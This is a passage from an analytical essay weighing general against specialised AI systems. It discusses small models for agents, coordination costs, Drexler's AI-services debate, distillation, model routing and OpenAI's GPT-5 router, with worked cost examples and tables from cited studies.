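Engineers have made a more concrete case, based on how companies build agents. An agent that handles refund requests may call a language model many times per request, for example to find the order number, choose a tool, fill in a form and write a short confirmation. Companies usually send all these calls to one large general model. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the calls are repetitive and narrow, so small models should handle them by default and large models only when necessary. They call a model small if it can run on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 included most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

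Belcak and colleagues make three claims about small models. The first is that they are good enough. Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, matched models of 30 billion on tests of common sense and programming and ran about 15 times faster. An 8-billion-parameter model from Salesforce was better at calling tools than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both leading general models at the time. The second claim is that small models suit agents better. The program that runs an agent needs answers in one exact format, and a model fine-tuned only on that format is less likely to produce another. The third is that small models are cheaper. They say that serving a 7-billion-parameter model involves between a thirtieth and a tenth of the energy, computing and delay of serving one with 70 to 175 billion. They also say that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on a graphics chip, so a developer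 can change its behaviour overnight.

Much of this evidence shows that small models are capable, but that doesn't mean narrow ones are. Phi-2, for example, is a general model. Some of the evidence also compares small models with older large models. The SmolLM2 models matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, but a buyer would compare them with large models on sale at the same time.

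The size of the running-cost advantage also matters less than it appears to. A model that costs a tenth as much to run saves 90% of the large model's cost on each use, and one that costs a thirtieth saves about 97%. Moving from the first to the second lowers the break-even volume by only 7%. The extra cost of building and maintaining the narrow system matters more, and Belcak and colleagues propose a way to keep it low:

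1. Record the agent's calls to the large model and the answers it gives.
2. Collect 10,000 to 100,000 examples and remove personal or confidential data.
3. Group similar calls to find the tasks that recur.
4. Choose a small model for each of these tasks.
5. Fine-tune it on the examples, possibly using distillation from the large model.
6. Retrain it from time to time as the work changes.

A firm that did this would wait to see which tasks take off before building narrow systems for them. It would need the large model first, both to do the work and to produce the training examples.

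Belcak and colleagues also estimate how many calls small models could take over in three agents whose code is public. They judged this from what each agent does and did not test the estimates by replacing the models. The last two columns of the table add a calculation that assumes every call to the large model costs the same and a call to a small model costs a tenth as much.

| Agent | Calls that small models could handle | Running cost compared with using the large model throughout | Large model's share of that cost |
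|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT (imitates a software company) | 60% | 46% | 87% |
| Open Operator (automates office workflows) | 40% | 64% | 94% |
| Cradle (operates a computer through its screen) | 70% | 37% | 81% |

The savings would be substantial. Small specialised models would handle most of the calls in MetaGPT or Cradle, but most of the money would still go to the large model, so which kind of model seemed more widely adopted would depend on whether one counted calls or spending.

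The researchers answer three objections. The first is that a large model will always do better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that the studies behind this belief hold the model's design fixed and ignore fine-tuning, and that small models make it practical to use more computation to reason about each request. They also argue that agents break their work into steps so simple that a deep understanding of language is of little use. This last argument assumes that the work has already been divided well.

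The second objection is that general models may be cheaper to run, because their host can pool requests from many customers and keep its chips busy, while a specialised model may sit idle for much of the day. A firm that runs its own models also has to pay people to maintain them. Belcak and colleagues call this a valid view and say that "the jury is still out", although they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help small models. The third objection is that small models might have worked just as well, but large ones have too great a head start. Belcak and colleagues accept this as a distinct possibility.

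Belcak and colleagues invited critiques and promised to publish all the correspondence on a website run by Nvidia, the chip company they work for. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, a survey from later in 2025, also recommends small models for most agent work, with large ones only for the hardest cases, such as long chains of reasoning or judgements that affect safety.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in the question, though it isn't obvious which answer would suit it. It sells chips to the data centres that run large models, and it makes graphics chips for personal computers, which can run small ones. Two of the seven model families that Belcak and colleagues cite as evidence of small models' ability are Nvidia's. They also mention its Dynamo software as a reason specialised models should become easier to host. They state that their views don't necessarily reflect those of their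 employer.

Agents still mostly use large models, which needs explaining if small ones are so much cheaper. Belcak and colleagues blame the money already invested in data centres (an estimated $57 billion), developers' habit of judging small models on general benchmarks, and a lack of publicity for small models. They may be right, but developers may also be responding to costs that a comparison of running costs omits, above all the cost of making many models work together.

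### Whether coordination stays cheap

The weakest premise in the case for specialisation is that dividing the work adds little cost. Suppose a customer writes in German to ask for a refund. One system translates the letter, a second works out what the customer wants, a third finds the order, a fourth updates the refund table and a fifth drafts the reply. If each of the four hand-offs loses or garbles something in 2% of cases, and nothing catches the mistakes, about 8% of requests will go wrong between systems, even if every system does its own job perfectly.

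The break-even formula can include coordination as an extra cost per use of the narrow system. If coordination costs 0.3 cent per use in the translation example, the narrow system's saving falls from 0.8 cent to 0.5 cent per use, and the break-even volume rises from 7.5 million to 12 million uses. A coordination cost of 0.8 cent per use would eliminate the saving.

Garfinkel later raised the same problem with a comparison to cooking. Three people who make a meal together have to decide who does what and keep track of each other's progress, and this effort can outweigh the benefits of specialisation. Human supervision also takes time. Hanson quotes a review of Drexler's report by Peter McCluskey, who considered a project to cure cancer in which people check that each smaller goal is compatible with human welfare. McCluskey guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours to months, compared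 with letting a single agent run the project.

The usual reply is that AI will do the coordinating. Drexler treats coordination as one more service that developers can automate. Garfinkel expected this response to his objection, but said he was unsure whether it was convincing in the long run.

The strength of this reply depends on the work. For a fixed procedure such as the refund request, an ordinary program can call each model in turn, as in some agents Belcak and colleagues describe. The program costs very little to run, but someone has to lay out the steps beforehand. For open-ended requests, they suggest putting a large general model in charge and having it call small ones. The firm then has both general and narrow systems, and the narrow ones have to be worth the trouble of calling.

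A general coordinator also has to judge whether the answers it receives are good. If it can tell a good translation of a German contract from a bad one, it can probably translate the contract fairly well itself, so handing the job over makes sense only if the specialist is cheaper or noticeably better. But some work is much easier to check than to do, such as code that has to pass a set of tests, and there a coordinator can safely use a specialist whose job it couldn't do itself.

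## The case that general systems will be adopted

Besides reducing the work of coordination, advocates argue, a general system might spare developers from building the same abilities many times, learn from examples outside a field that has few of its own, and spare users from finding a new tool whenever their work changes. Some of these benefits go to developers who train a general model, even if they then sell a product that does one job. Others arise only if buyers use a general assistant or have one agent do a whole job from beginning to end. An argument can therefore be right about how companies will train models without settling which products people will use.

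### Abilities that many tasks share

In *Comments on CAIS*, a critique of Drexler's comprehensive AI services, Ngo (2019) points out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of the tasks they do. He argues that if many AI services also need the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to unify them. For example, a service that sorts complaints, one that drafts refusals and one that fills in refund tables all have to understand a customer's letter. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each system costs $60,000 to build, and $50,000 of that goes on teaching it to understand business letters. A company that builds ten separate systems would pay $500,000 for that ability, instead of $50,000 for a single system.

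Separate products can also share an ability, though. In an online discussion of Drexler's report, one reader described a language model that text classifiers, an autocorrect tool and a translation service would all use, and that would improve by learning from all their errors. Someone pays for language understanding once, and customers still buy several narrow products. The saving is a good reason to train a general model, but it doesn't show whether people will use general or narrow products.

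Ngo's other point about efficiency is stronger. People pick up new tasks quickly, and nobody would have to keep retraining a system that could do the same. GPT-3 partly demonstrated this a year later, when it attempted SuperGLUE without fine-tuning. A firm with a new kind of form to process can describe it to an assistant the same day. This saves the firm set-up costs, but the assistant may still cost more per use than a system tuned for the form.

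Ngo is broadly sympathetic to Drexler's claim that AI services will be able to replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone builds a single system that outperforms people at nearly everything. He doubts that the services would stay competitive once such a system exists.

### Training a whole system at once

Rohin Shah's objection to Drexler is about quality. Engineers used to build many AI systems from parts with set roles. A translation program, for example, might have had one part that chose words and another that ordered them. In end-to-end training, a developer trains the whole system to produce the final result, using examples such as letters paired with their translations, and any division of labour inside the system emerges from training.

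Shah noted in 2019 that this approach had beaten structured designs in image recognition and language processing, and that robotics seemed to be going the same way. He expected an integrated system to outperform a collection of services at any particular task, given enough data, computing power and model capacity. He conceded that the collection would cope better with situations unlike those in its training, and said he was relying on both empirical evidence and intuition.

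Two years later Shah restated the claim as a forecast about timing. He expects that, at any given time, structured systems will do the most complex tasks AI can manage. As data and computing grow, integrated systems will take over those tasks, and people will find more complex ones for structured systems. For example, a chain of five systems might handle refund requests until a single system can, and by then a longer chain might be handling insurance claims. If he is right, both kinds will be in use until AI reaches human level or a little beyond, which is as far as he would extend the forecast.

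The computer scientist Rich Sutton drew a similar conclusion, the "bitter lesson", from the history of AI. As Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* recounts it, methods that improve with more computing have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human expertise. In chess, for example, brute-force search on specialised hardware beat programs full of chess knowledge. But the winning machine could play only chess, so a general method can produce a very narrow system. Similarly, a developer can train a translation program end to end without teaching it anything else. Shah's evidence therefore counts against dividing one task among hand-designed parts, but it counts against specialising by task only if learning one task helps a system with another.

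Drexler thought such help would be limited. In correspondence that Shah published, he argued that a broad set of tasks contains many separate paths from input to result, so nobody can train the whole set end to end as one task. He expected few direct links between skills such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek. Shah suspected that these skills look separate because human minds are limited, but said he didn't know how to argue the point further. Another participant suggested training one network to play Mario and another to translate Greek, connecting their inner layers, and seeing how heavily the trained networks rely on the connections.

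### Fields with few examples

The benefit of learning tasks together is easiest to see when examples are scarce. Garfinkel illustrated this in a comment on Eevee's post with a system that writes Shakespearean sonnets. Shakespeare left only 154 sonnets, so a developer has to train a model on a large body of English first and then fine-tune it on them. If there were a trillion, Garfinkel imagined, the best method would be to train the system on sonnets alone.

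Another comment on the post cited a translation experiment at Google as a practical example. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) trained single models to translate 100 languages into English and compared them with 100 separate models, each tuned for one language. Google had collected the training text from the web, with billions of examples for the most common languages and only tens of thousands for the rarest. The table gives average scores on the same kind of scale as GPT-3's translation scores. A core-year is one core of a Google AI chip running for a year.

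| System | Parameters | Average score | Training cost (core-years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate models | 0.4 billion each | 30.8 | 29 |
| One shared model, every part used for every word | 2.3 billion | 36.9 | 235.5 |
| One shared model, few parts used at a time | 37.5 billion | 39.0 | 6 |
| One shared model, few parts used at a time | 600 billion | 44.3 | 22 |

The largest shared model scored 13.5 points higher than the separate models and took less computing to train. A much smaller shared model scored 8.2 points higher than the separate models with about a fifth of their computing. The saving depended on the design, since the shared model that used all its parameters for every word took eight times as much computing as the separate models. The more efficient shared models send each fragment of text to at most two small networks in a layer, using a later version of the design that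 Drexler had cited as evidence for specialisation.

The gain varies by language. A rare language benefits from what the model learns about the others. A common language already has plenty of examples and must share the model's capacity with the rest, so a shared model that is too small translates it worse than a separate model would. Lepikhin and colleagues reduced this problem by making the model very large. Their average also weights every language equally, although people translate far more letters from German than from most of the other 99, so it probably overstates the gain on a typical letter.

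The shared model is general across languages, but it only translates. Garfinkel drew the same distinction in his comment, arguing that scarce data can push developers towards general training while the systems people use stay narrow. The argument is also weaker in fields with plenty of data, such as translation between the main European languages.

### One model for every field

Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, made a more recent case for general models in *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, a February 2026 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He describes an early project with 300 million images. His team first trained on all of them, then made specialists for groups of categories, such as mammals or indoor scenes. The specialists worked much better when the team combined them, but running perhaps 50 models together was "not a very practical thing to serve". Dean says this problem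 originally motivated distillation, which let the team compress what the specialists had learned into one model small enough to use.

Specialisation improved quality in that project, but Google still wanted to run a single model. Part of the difficulty came from consulting the specialists as a group. A firm that sent each picture only to the relevant specialist would use less computing, but it would have to know in advance which one was relevant. The merged model was also narrow, because it only classified images. According to the programme's notes, general models that handle text, images and video now tend to beat models built for one industry, though fine-tuning for an industry sometimes still makes sense.

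Foundation Capital's *There will be no god model* gives the opposing case. A laboratory that improves its general model has to preserve the model's ability at a wide range of tasks, while a start-up with a single product does not. The competition between languages in Google's translation model is a small example of this problem. One of Dean's interviewers also noted that a common form of further training can improve a model in one area and make it worse in others. He hoped that distillation could merge the gains without the losses, but knew of little research on this. Dean replied that distilled models come very close to the large models they imitate. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that distillation can merge gains from different areas without losses.

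Both sides have a stake in the answer. Dean helps to run Google's general models. Foundation Capital invests in start-ups, and it got the phrase "artificial narrow intelligence" from the chief executive of one of them. *The Case for Specialized AI*, by another investor, Contrary Research, argues that as general models become interchangeable, lasting value moves to specialised systems built into customers' work. That is mainly a forecast about who will earn the profits, and it could come true even if a few general models did most of the computing.

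### Work that nobody can list in advance

Garfinkel also considered a buyer who doesn't know what tasks will come up. A flexible system may be more efficient for this buyer if it is slow or expensive to build narrow systems, find the right existing one or switch between them. The saving here is mostly in adoption cost, and it can be large even when a good specialised product is already on sale.

Suppose a firm needs to translate safety notices for a new supplier, and that finding, testing and connecting a specialised service takes $2,000 of staff time. At the earlier prices, the service saves 0.8 cent per translation, so the firm needs 250,000 translations to recover the $2,000. If the contract with the supplier ends after 10,000, the firm recovers only $80. An assistant that the clerk already knows how to use is the better choice, even though it costs five times as much per translation.

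Tasks also change because the systems improve. Dean's other interviewer suggested that cheap models might soon be good enough for nearly everything people ask. Dean answered that this would be true only if people kept asking for the same things. A year earlier he had used Google's models for fairly simple programming, and now he gives them much harder work. He gave the example of a report on every renewable-energy installation in the world. A firm that built narrow systems would have to keep building new ones as requests changed.

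The argument from cost and ease of use is the strongest one for a general deployed system, because the person who chooses the system gets the saving. The argument holds even if several agents or models run behind the chat window. Drexler's software for matching tasks to services could in principle offer the same flexibility, with automated development creating any missing services. Garfinkel's doubts about automated coordination apply to this reply too.

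The break-even formula limits this reply. If a clerk makes a request only once and a narrow system would save 0.8 cent on it, building, finding and checking that system has to cost less than 0.8 cent. Automated development might bring the cost that low for small variations on existing services. For a request unlike anything before it, the first use would still be slow and expensive, as Drexler acknowledges. Automated development also can't produce more genuine Shakespeare sonnets, so the argument from scarce data still holds. A developer could generate imitations with a general model, but would then need the general model.

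### Work that doesn't divide cleanly

Ngo doubts that every complex task can be divided among services, and gives the writing of his own critique as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind as he wrote. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on a wide range of background knowledge, and changed during the writing. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that wrote the essay.

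Ngo adds that this doesn't rule out an advanced AI having parts. He objects to parts whose roles and connections people have to specify, or at least understand, because he expects parts that emerge from training to work much better. A general system could therefore contain a good deal of specialisation, but Ngo thinks people shouldn't call its parts services, just as they wouldn't call each lobe of the brain a service.

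Researchers have since measured what dividing the work costs. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) defines the coordination cost of a task as

C = Σₜ |yₜ| + T × c

where T is the number of rounds, |yₜ| is the length of the message an agent writes in round t, and c is the cost of synchronising the agents in each round. Suppose five systems handle a refund request in five rounds, each writes 200 tokens, and each synchronisation costs as much as 100 more. The total is 1,500 tokens, of which the customer sees the last 200. A single agent would need to do some of the same reasoning, but it wouldn't have to restate each step for a colleague.

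Whether a team is worth this cost depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The single agents and the teams had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. In one kind of team, the agents worked independently and a program joined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with each other, or did both. The table shows average success rates on four of the six tests, with changes relative to the single agent.

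| Test | Single agent | Best kind of team | Change with best team | Change with worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

The two remaining tests had only 20 tasks each. Every kind of team did 2% to 15% worse at repairing software, and results on command-line work ranged from 2% better to 19% worse.

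Financial analysis is easy to divide because agents can research different sources at the same time, but the Minecraft tasks are short sequences in which each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and finished in three turns. In the team, only the third agent did necessary work. The first researched the recipe, which took no time to find, and the second checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

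Kim and colleagues also found that teams of agents tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of a test's tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more of today's work, which favours using one agent. But if Dean is right that people respond to better models by asking for harder things, there will always be new work below the threshold.

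These experiments are weaker evidence about narrow systems than about teams. Kim and colleagues paired one model with one arrangement in each configuration, so they measured the drawbacks of dividing the work without the benefit of real specialists. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that teams are easiest to justify when their members differ, for example in their models, permissions, owners or verifiable expertise. DeepL's connector meets that standard, unlike five copies of one assistant with different job titles. The review also warns that some reported gains from teams disappear when the single agent gets the same computing budget.

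Dividing work between AI agents can make the result worse even when the instructions are clear. *The Specification Gap* (2026) describes an experiment in which two AI models wrote software, sometimes with one agent doing all of it and sometimes with agents writing separate pieces. Even with full specifications, the divided version scored 25 to 30 percentage points lower. In a typical failure, one agent stored records as a list while another expected a dictionary, in which a program looks items up by name. Coordination itself accounted for 16 to 20 points of the gap, and the rest arose because the separate agents couldn't see some code that the single agent could. However, the agents were deliberately steered towards particular data structures, so ordinary agents might clash less often. The divided version also did better on 13.7% of the tasks with full specifications.

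*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that structured coordination helps to control the overhead that builds up as a team gains agents. Kim and colleagues found that coordination also helped to limit errors. They estimated from the agents' working records that mistakes multiplied 17-fold when agents worked independently and about 4-fold when a coordinator checked their output. The difference was much smaller in finished tasks, where the teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

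### Firms run by copies of one AI

Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, applies the argument from coordination to whole companies. Many industries have large economies of scale, but companies stop growing because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than their number. Dai attributes most of this cost to differences in what people want. Managers have to monitor employees, employees compete for promotion, and departments keep information from each other. If every worker were a copy of one AI that shared the chief executive's aims, these costs would almost vanish and companies could grow far larger. Dai sees no reason, on efficiency grounds alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't run the entire economy.

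Dai took this as a further reason to expect competition to replace Drexler's services with a general AI. Shah agreed that different services would probably have conflicting aims, but he thought the main case for services was that they are technically easier to build, which Dai's argument doesn't address.

Shah also questioned whether conflicting aims are the main problem in large companies. In his experience, the difficulty was that the company's plan was too large and complex for him to understand easily. Dai replied that a company of like-minded workers could let its divisions run almost as separate firms, under a chief executive who looked for the rare cases where they should cooperate. Shah came to think that conflicting aims are a bigger problem than the others. Dai was still somewhat unsure, because Hanson had remarked that people with identical values can still coordinate badly.

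The later experiments with agents partly support that doubt. The agents in a team ran on the same model and worked towards the same goal, so they had little reason to hide anything, yet they did much worse than a single agent on the Minecraft tasks. The experiments used small teams on short tasks, and the agents were far from the human-level AI that Dai assumes, but the results show that communication has overhead even between copies of one system.

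Even if Dai is right, one general system need not do every job. He says that each copy could specialise in an area and probably still share the aims of the whole. A firm could also avoid conflicting aims by using narrow tools, because a translation program has no aims of its own. The company that sells the program does have its own interests, so Dai's argument may be a better reason for a very large firm to build its own narrow systems than to stop using narrow systems.

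## The case that specialised systems will be built on general models

A company can train one general model and make many narrow products from it, as Google did with TranslateGemma, so it pays for the broad training only once.

### Paying for broad training once

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, made this argument in 2023 as a revision of Drexler. He thought Drexler's report had neglected foundation models, another name for general models. The report gave him the impression, which he said Drexler may not have intended, that developers would train a new model from scratch for every job, using as little computing as the job allowed. That might make sense with the tiny training budgets of 2018, but it would be extremely wasteful if training a model to do its job adequately took 10²⁵ operations.

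Barnett gave an example with invented numbers. Suppose automating any one task, such as translating, stacking boxes or driving, costs $1 trillion. Companies would automate the most profitable tasks first and reach the others slowly. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but ten tasks cost $1.009 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Society would go quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything. Barnett called this one big "lump" of innovation, the opposite of what Hanson had predicted. He accepted that the change might be less sudden in practice, because each version of GPT was only somewhat more general than the one before.

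He still expected companies to specialise the models they deploy, because general models cost more to run. A company would fine-tune a general model and then compress it as far as the task allowed. A model doing a chief executive's job might have to stay very general, but a translation model could probably run with far less computing.

The example depends heavily on adaptation being cheap. If the general model and each adaptation cost $500 billion, automating ten tasks would cost $5.5 trillion and happen much more gradually. Brookings found that customising ready-made vision models raises their cost substantially, so the general model may cost far less than a thousand times as much as an adaptation.

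A general model also competes with the products made from it. Buyers can use the model unadapted, so an adapted version has to earn back the cost of adaptation. The break-even formula still applies, with Bᵢ now standing for that cost alone. Cheaper adaptation lowers the break-even volume, but a model that is easy to adapt to a task may already do that task well enough with a few instructions.

### Drexler's reassessment

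Drexler revisited his report in the same year and thought its abstract model still fitted reality quite well, even though language models had turned out very differently from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but instead a single technology could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Developers were still adapting that technology to particular jobs, which made it cheaper and more reliable. His report had treated generality mainly as a challenge, but he now concluded that "Generality facilitates specialization".

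He also partly revised his view of general agents. His report had argued that packing many functions into one agent would be very complex, and he now wrote that language models weakened this argument significantly but not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected and that someone would probably build them, though he still saw no persuasive case that they would be more valuable. He expected the best general products to use several models, with the most versatile ones interpreting what people want and coordinating the rest.

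### Four ways to specialise a general model

The simplest way to specialise a general model is to give it instructions and reference documents, such as a refund policy or a glossary. This costs little to set up, but the model has to process the extra text every time. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a small business that answers 360,000 customer questions a month with GPT-4. Each prompt (the text sent to the model) averages 1,800 tokens, and each answer about 80. At the prices of the time this cost about $21,200 a month, 92% of it for the prompts. Prompts of 600 tokens would have cut the bill to about $8,200. In the formula, instructions keep the set-up cost Sᵢ low but raise the general system's running cost gᵢ.

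Fine-tuning moves some of that information into the model. The firm pays for examples, training and testing, which raises Bᵢ, and can then send shorter prompts. The answers may also improve, which would raise the quality term qᵢ. But a tuned model of the same size needs as much computing per token, and the firm may have to tune again when a better general model comes out.

Distillation reduces the computing needed for each token because the firm runs a smaller model. This raises Bᵢ and lowers rᵢ, the narrow system's running cost. Distillation suits work with a large volume of similar requests, because the small model learns only the kinds of answer in its training examples.

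A firm can use routing without building a new model for the task. It sends easy requests to a cheap model and the rest to an expensive one, which lowers the average running cost. The firm also has to pay for the router and bears the cost when the router sends a request to the wrong model.

### How a routing rule works

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, route requests between a strong model and a weak one in three steps:

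1. The router estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer.
2. It compares this probability with a threshold that the firm has chosen.
3. It sends the request to the weak model if the probability is below the threshold, and to the strong model otherwise.

A higher threshold saves more money but gives worse answers. The router learns to make its estimates by training on tens of thousands of votes from people who compared the answers of two anonymous models.

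Suppose a large model costs 1 cent per request and a small one costs 0.1 cent (these prices are invented), and the small model can handle 70% of requests. Using only the large model for 1,000 requests costs $10. A perfect router would send 700 of them to the small model and 300 to the large one, for a total of $3.70.

Now suppose the router misjudges a tenth of the requests of each kind. It sends 70 easy requests to the large model, which wastes 63 cents, and 30 hard ones to the small model, which answers them badly. The models cost $4.06. If a clerk spends 5 cents' worth of time correcting each bad answer, the total rises to $5.56, still well below the $10 it costs to use the large model for everything. But if each bad answer costs more than about 20 cents, or 24 seconds of work for a clerk who costs $30 an hour, using only the large model is cheaper. So even a fairly accurate router can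 lose money where mistakes are expensive.

Unlike a router, a cascade sends every request to the small model, checks the answer and calls the large model if the answer looks unreliable. With perfect checks, the 1,000 requests would cost $4, slightly more than with a perfect router, but the check can use the small model's answer as well as the question. However, the firm pays for both models on every hard request, as *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) points out. At these prices, a cascade costs more than the large model alone if the small model can handle fewer than 10% of requests.

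### What routing has saved

Chen and colleagues tested cascades of up to three models, chosen from 12 on sale in March 2023. GPT-4 cost 150 times as much as GPT-J, a small model, to read the same text. In one test, the models had to identify the direction of the gold price reported in headlines. The cascade tried GPT-J first, then another cheap model, then GPT-4, stopping when a small scoring model rated an answer reliable enough. In one setting, the cascade cost a fifth as much as GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. When it only had to match GPT-4's accuracy, it cost 98.3% less.

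The best-known result, the 98% saving, is the highest of three. The others were 73.3% for classifying sentences from legal cases and 59.2% for answering questions about a passage. The cascade also needed labelled examples similar to the requests it would receive. In practice, a firm using one would be building a narrow system out of general models, with some of the up-front costs that narrow systems have.

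Ong and colleagues routed queries between GPT-4, which cost about $24.70 per million tokens, and Mixtral, which cost $0.24. They measured how many fewer GPT-4 calls their best router needed than a router that chose at random to reach the same quality. A saving of 2 in the table means half as many GPT-4 calls.

| Test | Saving when closing half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 | Score, as a share of GPT-4's | Saving when closing 80% of the gap |
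|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions (MT Bench) | 3.66 | 95% | 2.49 |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 1.41 | 92% | 1.14 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 1.49 | 87% | 1.27 |

In their summary, Ong and colleagues claim savings of more than half without a loss of quality. Only the first row fits that claim, and even there the score is slightly lower. The routers trained only on people's votes did about as badly as random choice on the exam and mathematics questions, but they improved after Ong and colleagues added training examples closer to those tests. Running the router cost no more than 0.4% as much as GPT-4's answers.

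Independent comparisons have been less favourable. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) set up a public leaderboard because new routers were appearing faster than buyers could compare them. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods, some for accuracy and some for cost. In the cost tests, which covered 13 leading models, the best method matched GPT-5's accuracy at 31.7% lower cost. Several others did no better than using GPT-5 alone, and the method from *FrugalGPT* struggled to save money without losing accuracy. A commercial router from OpenRouter was 24.7% less accurate than GPT-5, though it chose from a different set of models.

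Models make different mistakes, so a perfect router would do much better than current ones. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) puts the best routers a few points above the best single model, and a perfect router roughly twenty points above the best routers. It is hard to identify the right model from the question alone. According to *The Routing Plateau* (2026), earlier studies found that trained routers tend to choose the same few models, and that a well-tuned method of picking whichever model worked on similar past questions does as well as more elaborate methods.

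The most discouraging result is from *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026), which tested six commercial routers in 14 settings, on 800 questions covering eight kinds of work. No router beat random choice between two well-chosen models at the same cost, and the worst was 10.5 percentage points less accurate. One reason is that many routers sent nearly all the questions from one source to the same model, regardless of difficulty. Another is that a strong model's advantage is largest on moderately hard questions. Both models usually fail the hardest ones, so the usual way of scoring routers gives developers little reason to send those to the stronger model.

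The two models in the random mix were Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Flash was only 1.6 points less accurate and cost 96% less. Routing can add little when the cheaper model is that good. Sending a random tenth of requests to Opus 5 would more than triple the cost and raise accuracy by about 0.16 points. Wang and colleagues built a router that took difficulty into account, and it was also no more accurate than random choice.

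Wang and colleagues, who work at the company Fastino Labs, also found little sign that models specialise by subject. A statistical model that gave each AI model a single ability score predicted its successes nearly as well as one that allowed for different strengths. Li and colleagues did find that different small models led in mathematics and in programming. Both results can hold if differences between subjects are large among small models but minor when a buyer chooses between a cheap model and a leading one. Neither study tested models that a firm had tuned for its own work, where the differences could be much larger. Wang and colleagues also used only English benchmark questions with a single reply.

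Longer tasks give a router more information to use. *Agent-as-a-Router* (2026) finds that no model leads in every kind of programming, and that lack of information limits routers more than poor reasoning does. Its own router, which gathers information as it works, did better than the alternatives and cost less than always using Claude Opus 4.6, although the paper treats its cost estimates as secondary. *TwinRouterBench* (2026) tests routers that choose a model for each step of an agent's work, counting the actual bill plus a penalty for unfinished tasks. A simple statistical router gave the best balance of cost and success among the methods tested.

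### The GPT-5 router

The largest public trial of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI told users that they no longer needed to pick the "right" model. According to the *GPT-5 System Card*, the router considered the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed and any explicit request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models.

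Four months later, OpenAI removed the router from its free plan and from Go, its cheapest subscription. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* quotes release notes of 11 December 2025 that announced the end of "automatic model switching for reasoning" on those plans. Their users would get the fast model by default, while subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

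Gizmodo's headline gives cost as the reason OpenAI withdrew its model router for free ChatGPT users. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%, and that the router had reduced the number of daily users because people preferred quick answers to better ones. The two explanations are compatible, since the router was sending free users to a slower and more expensive model. The evidence about users' preferences is second-hand, because the press accounts drew on a WIRED report.

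The router was supposed to make ChatGPT easier to use, but it apparently made it harder for these users. In the invented example's terms, OpenAI had left waiting time out of the loss from a wrong routing. A firm that routes its own invoices overnight wouldn't have this problem.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave users back control over how much ChatGPT thinks. *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Think button for free users with harder questions, and a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers set the amount of thinking for each answer. According to an OpenAI help page, the free plan's default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also powers the Think button. One model therefore does both the quick and the slow work for free users, much as OpenAI planned in 2025, when it said it would combine the router's models into one.

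### One family at several sizes

Developers also do some of the sorting themselves by selling a general model in several sizes. GPT-5 came in six versions, each replacing an older OpenAI model, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-5, a system of models*. By autumn 2026, free users of ChatGPT had GPT-5.6 Luna, Plus subscribers had the more capable GPT-5.6 Sol, and business customers and individuals on plans from $100 a month had a version powered by GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude models run from Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. In 2024, Claude 3 Opus cost 60 times as much as Claude 3 Haiku to generate the same amount of text.

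These models are all general but differ in capability and price. A firm that finds Sol too expensive for sorting complaints can switch to trying Luna right away, without collecting examples or training anything. This is an alternative to Barnett's picture, in which the firm would tune and compress a model for the job. The tuned model has to be enough better or cheaper than the smallest adequate model in the family to repay the cost of adapting it.

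### A forecast or a redefinition

Advocates of both general and specialised AI can cite a translation app that runs on a general model as support, since the model is general and the app is specialised. The view that specialised systems will be built on general models would be uninformative if every such case counted as a success for it.

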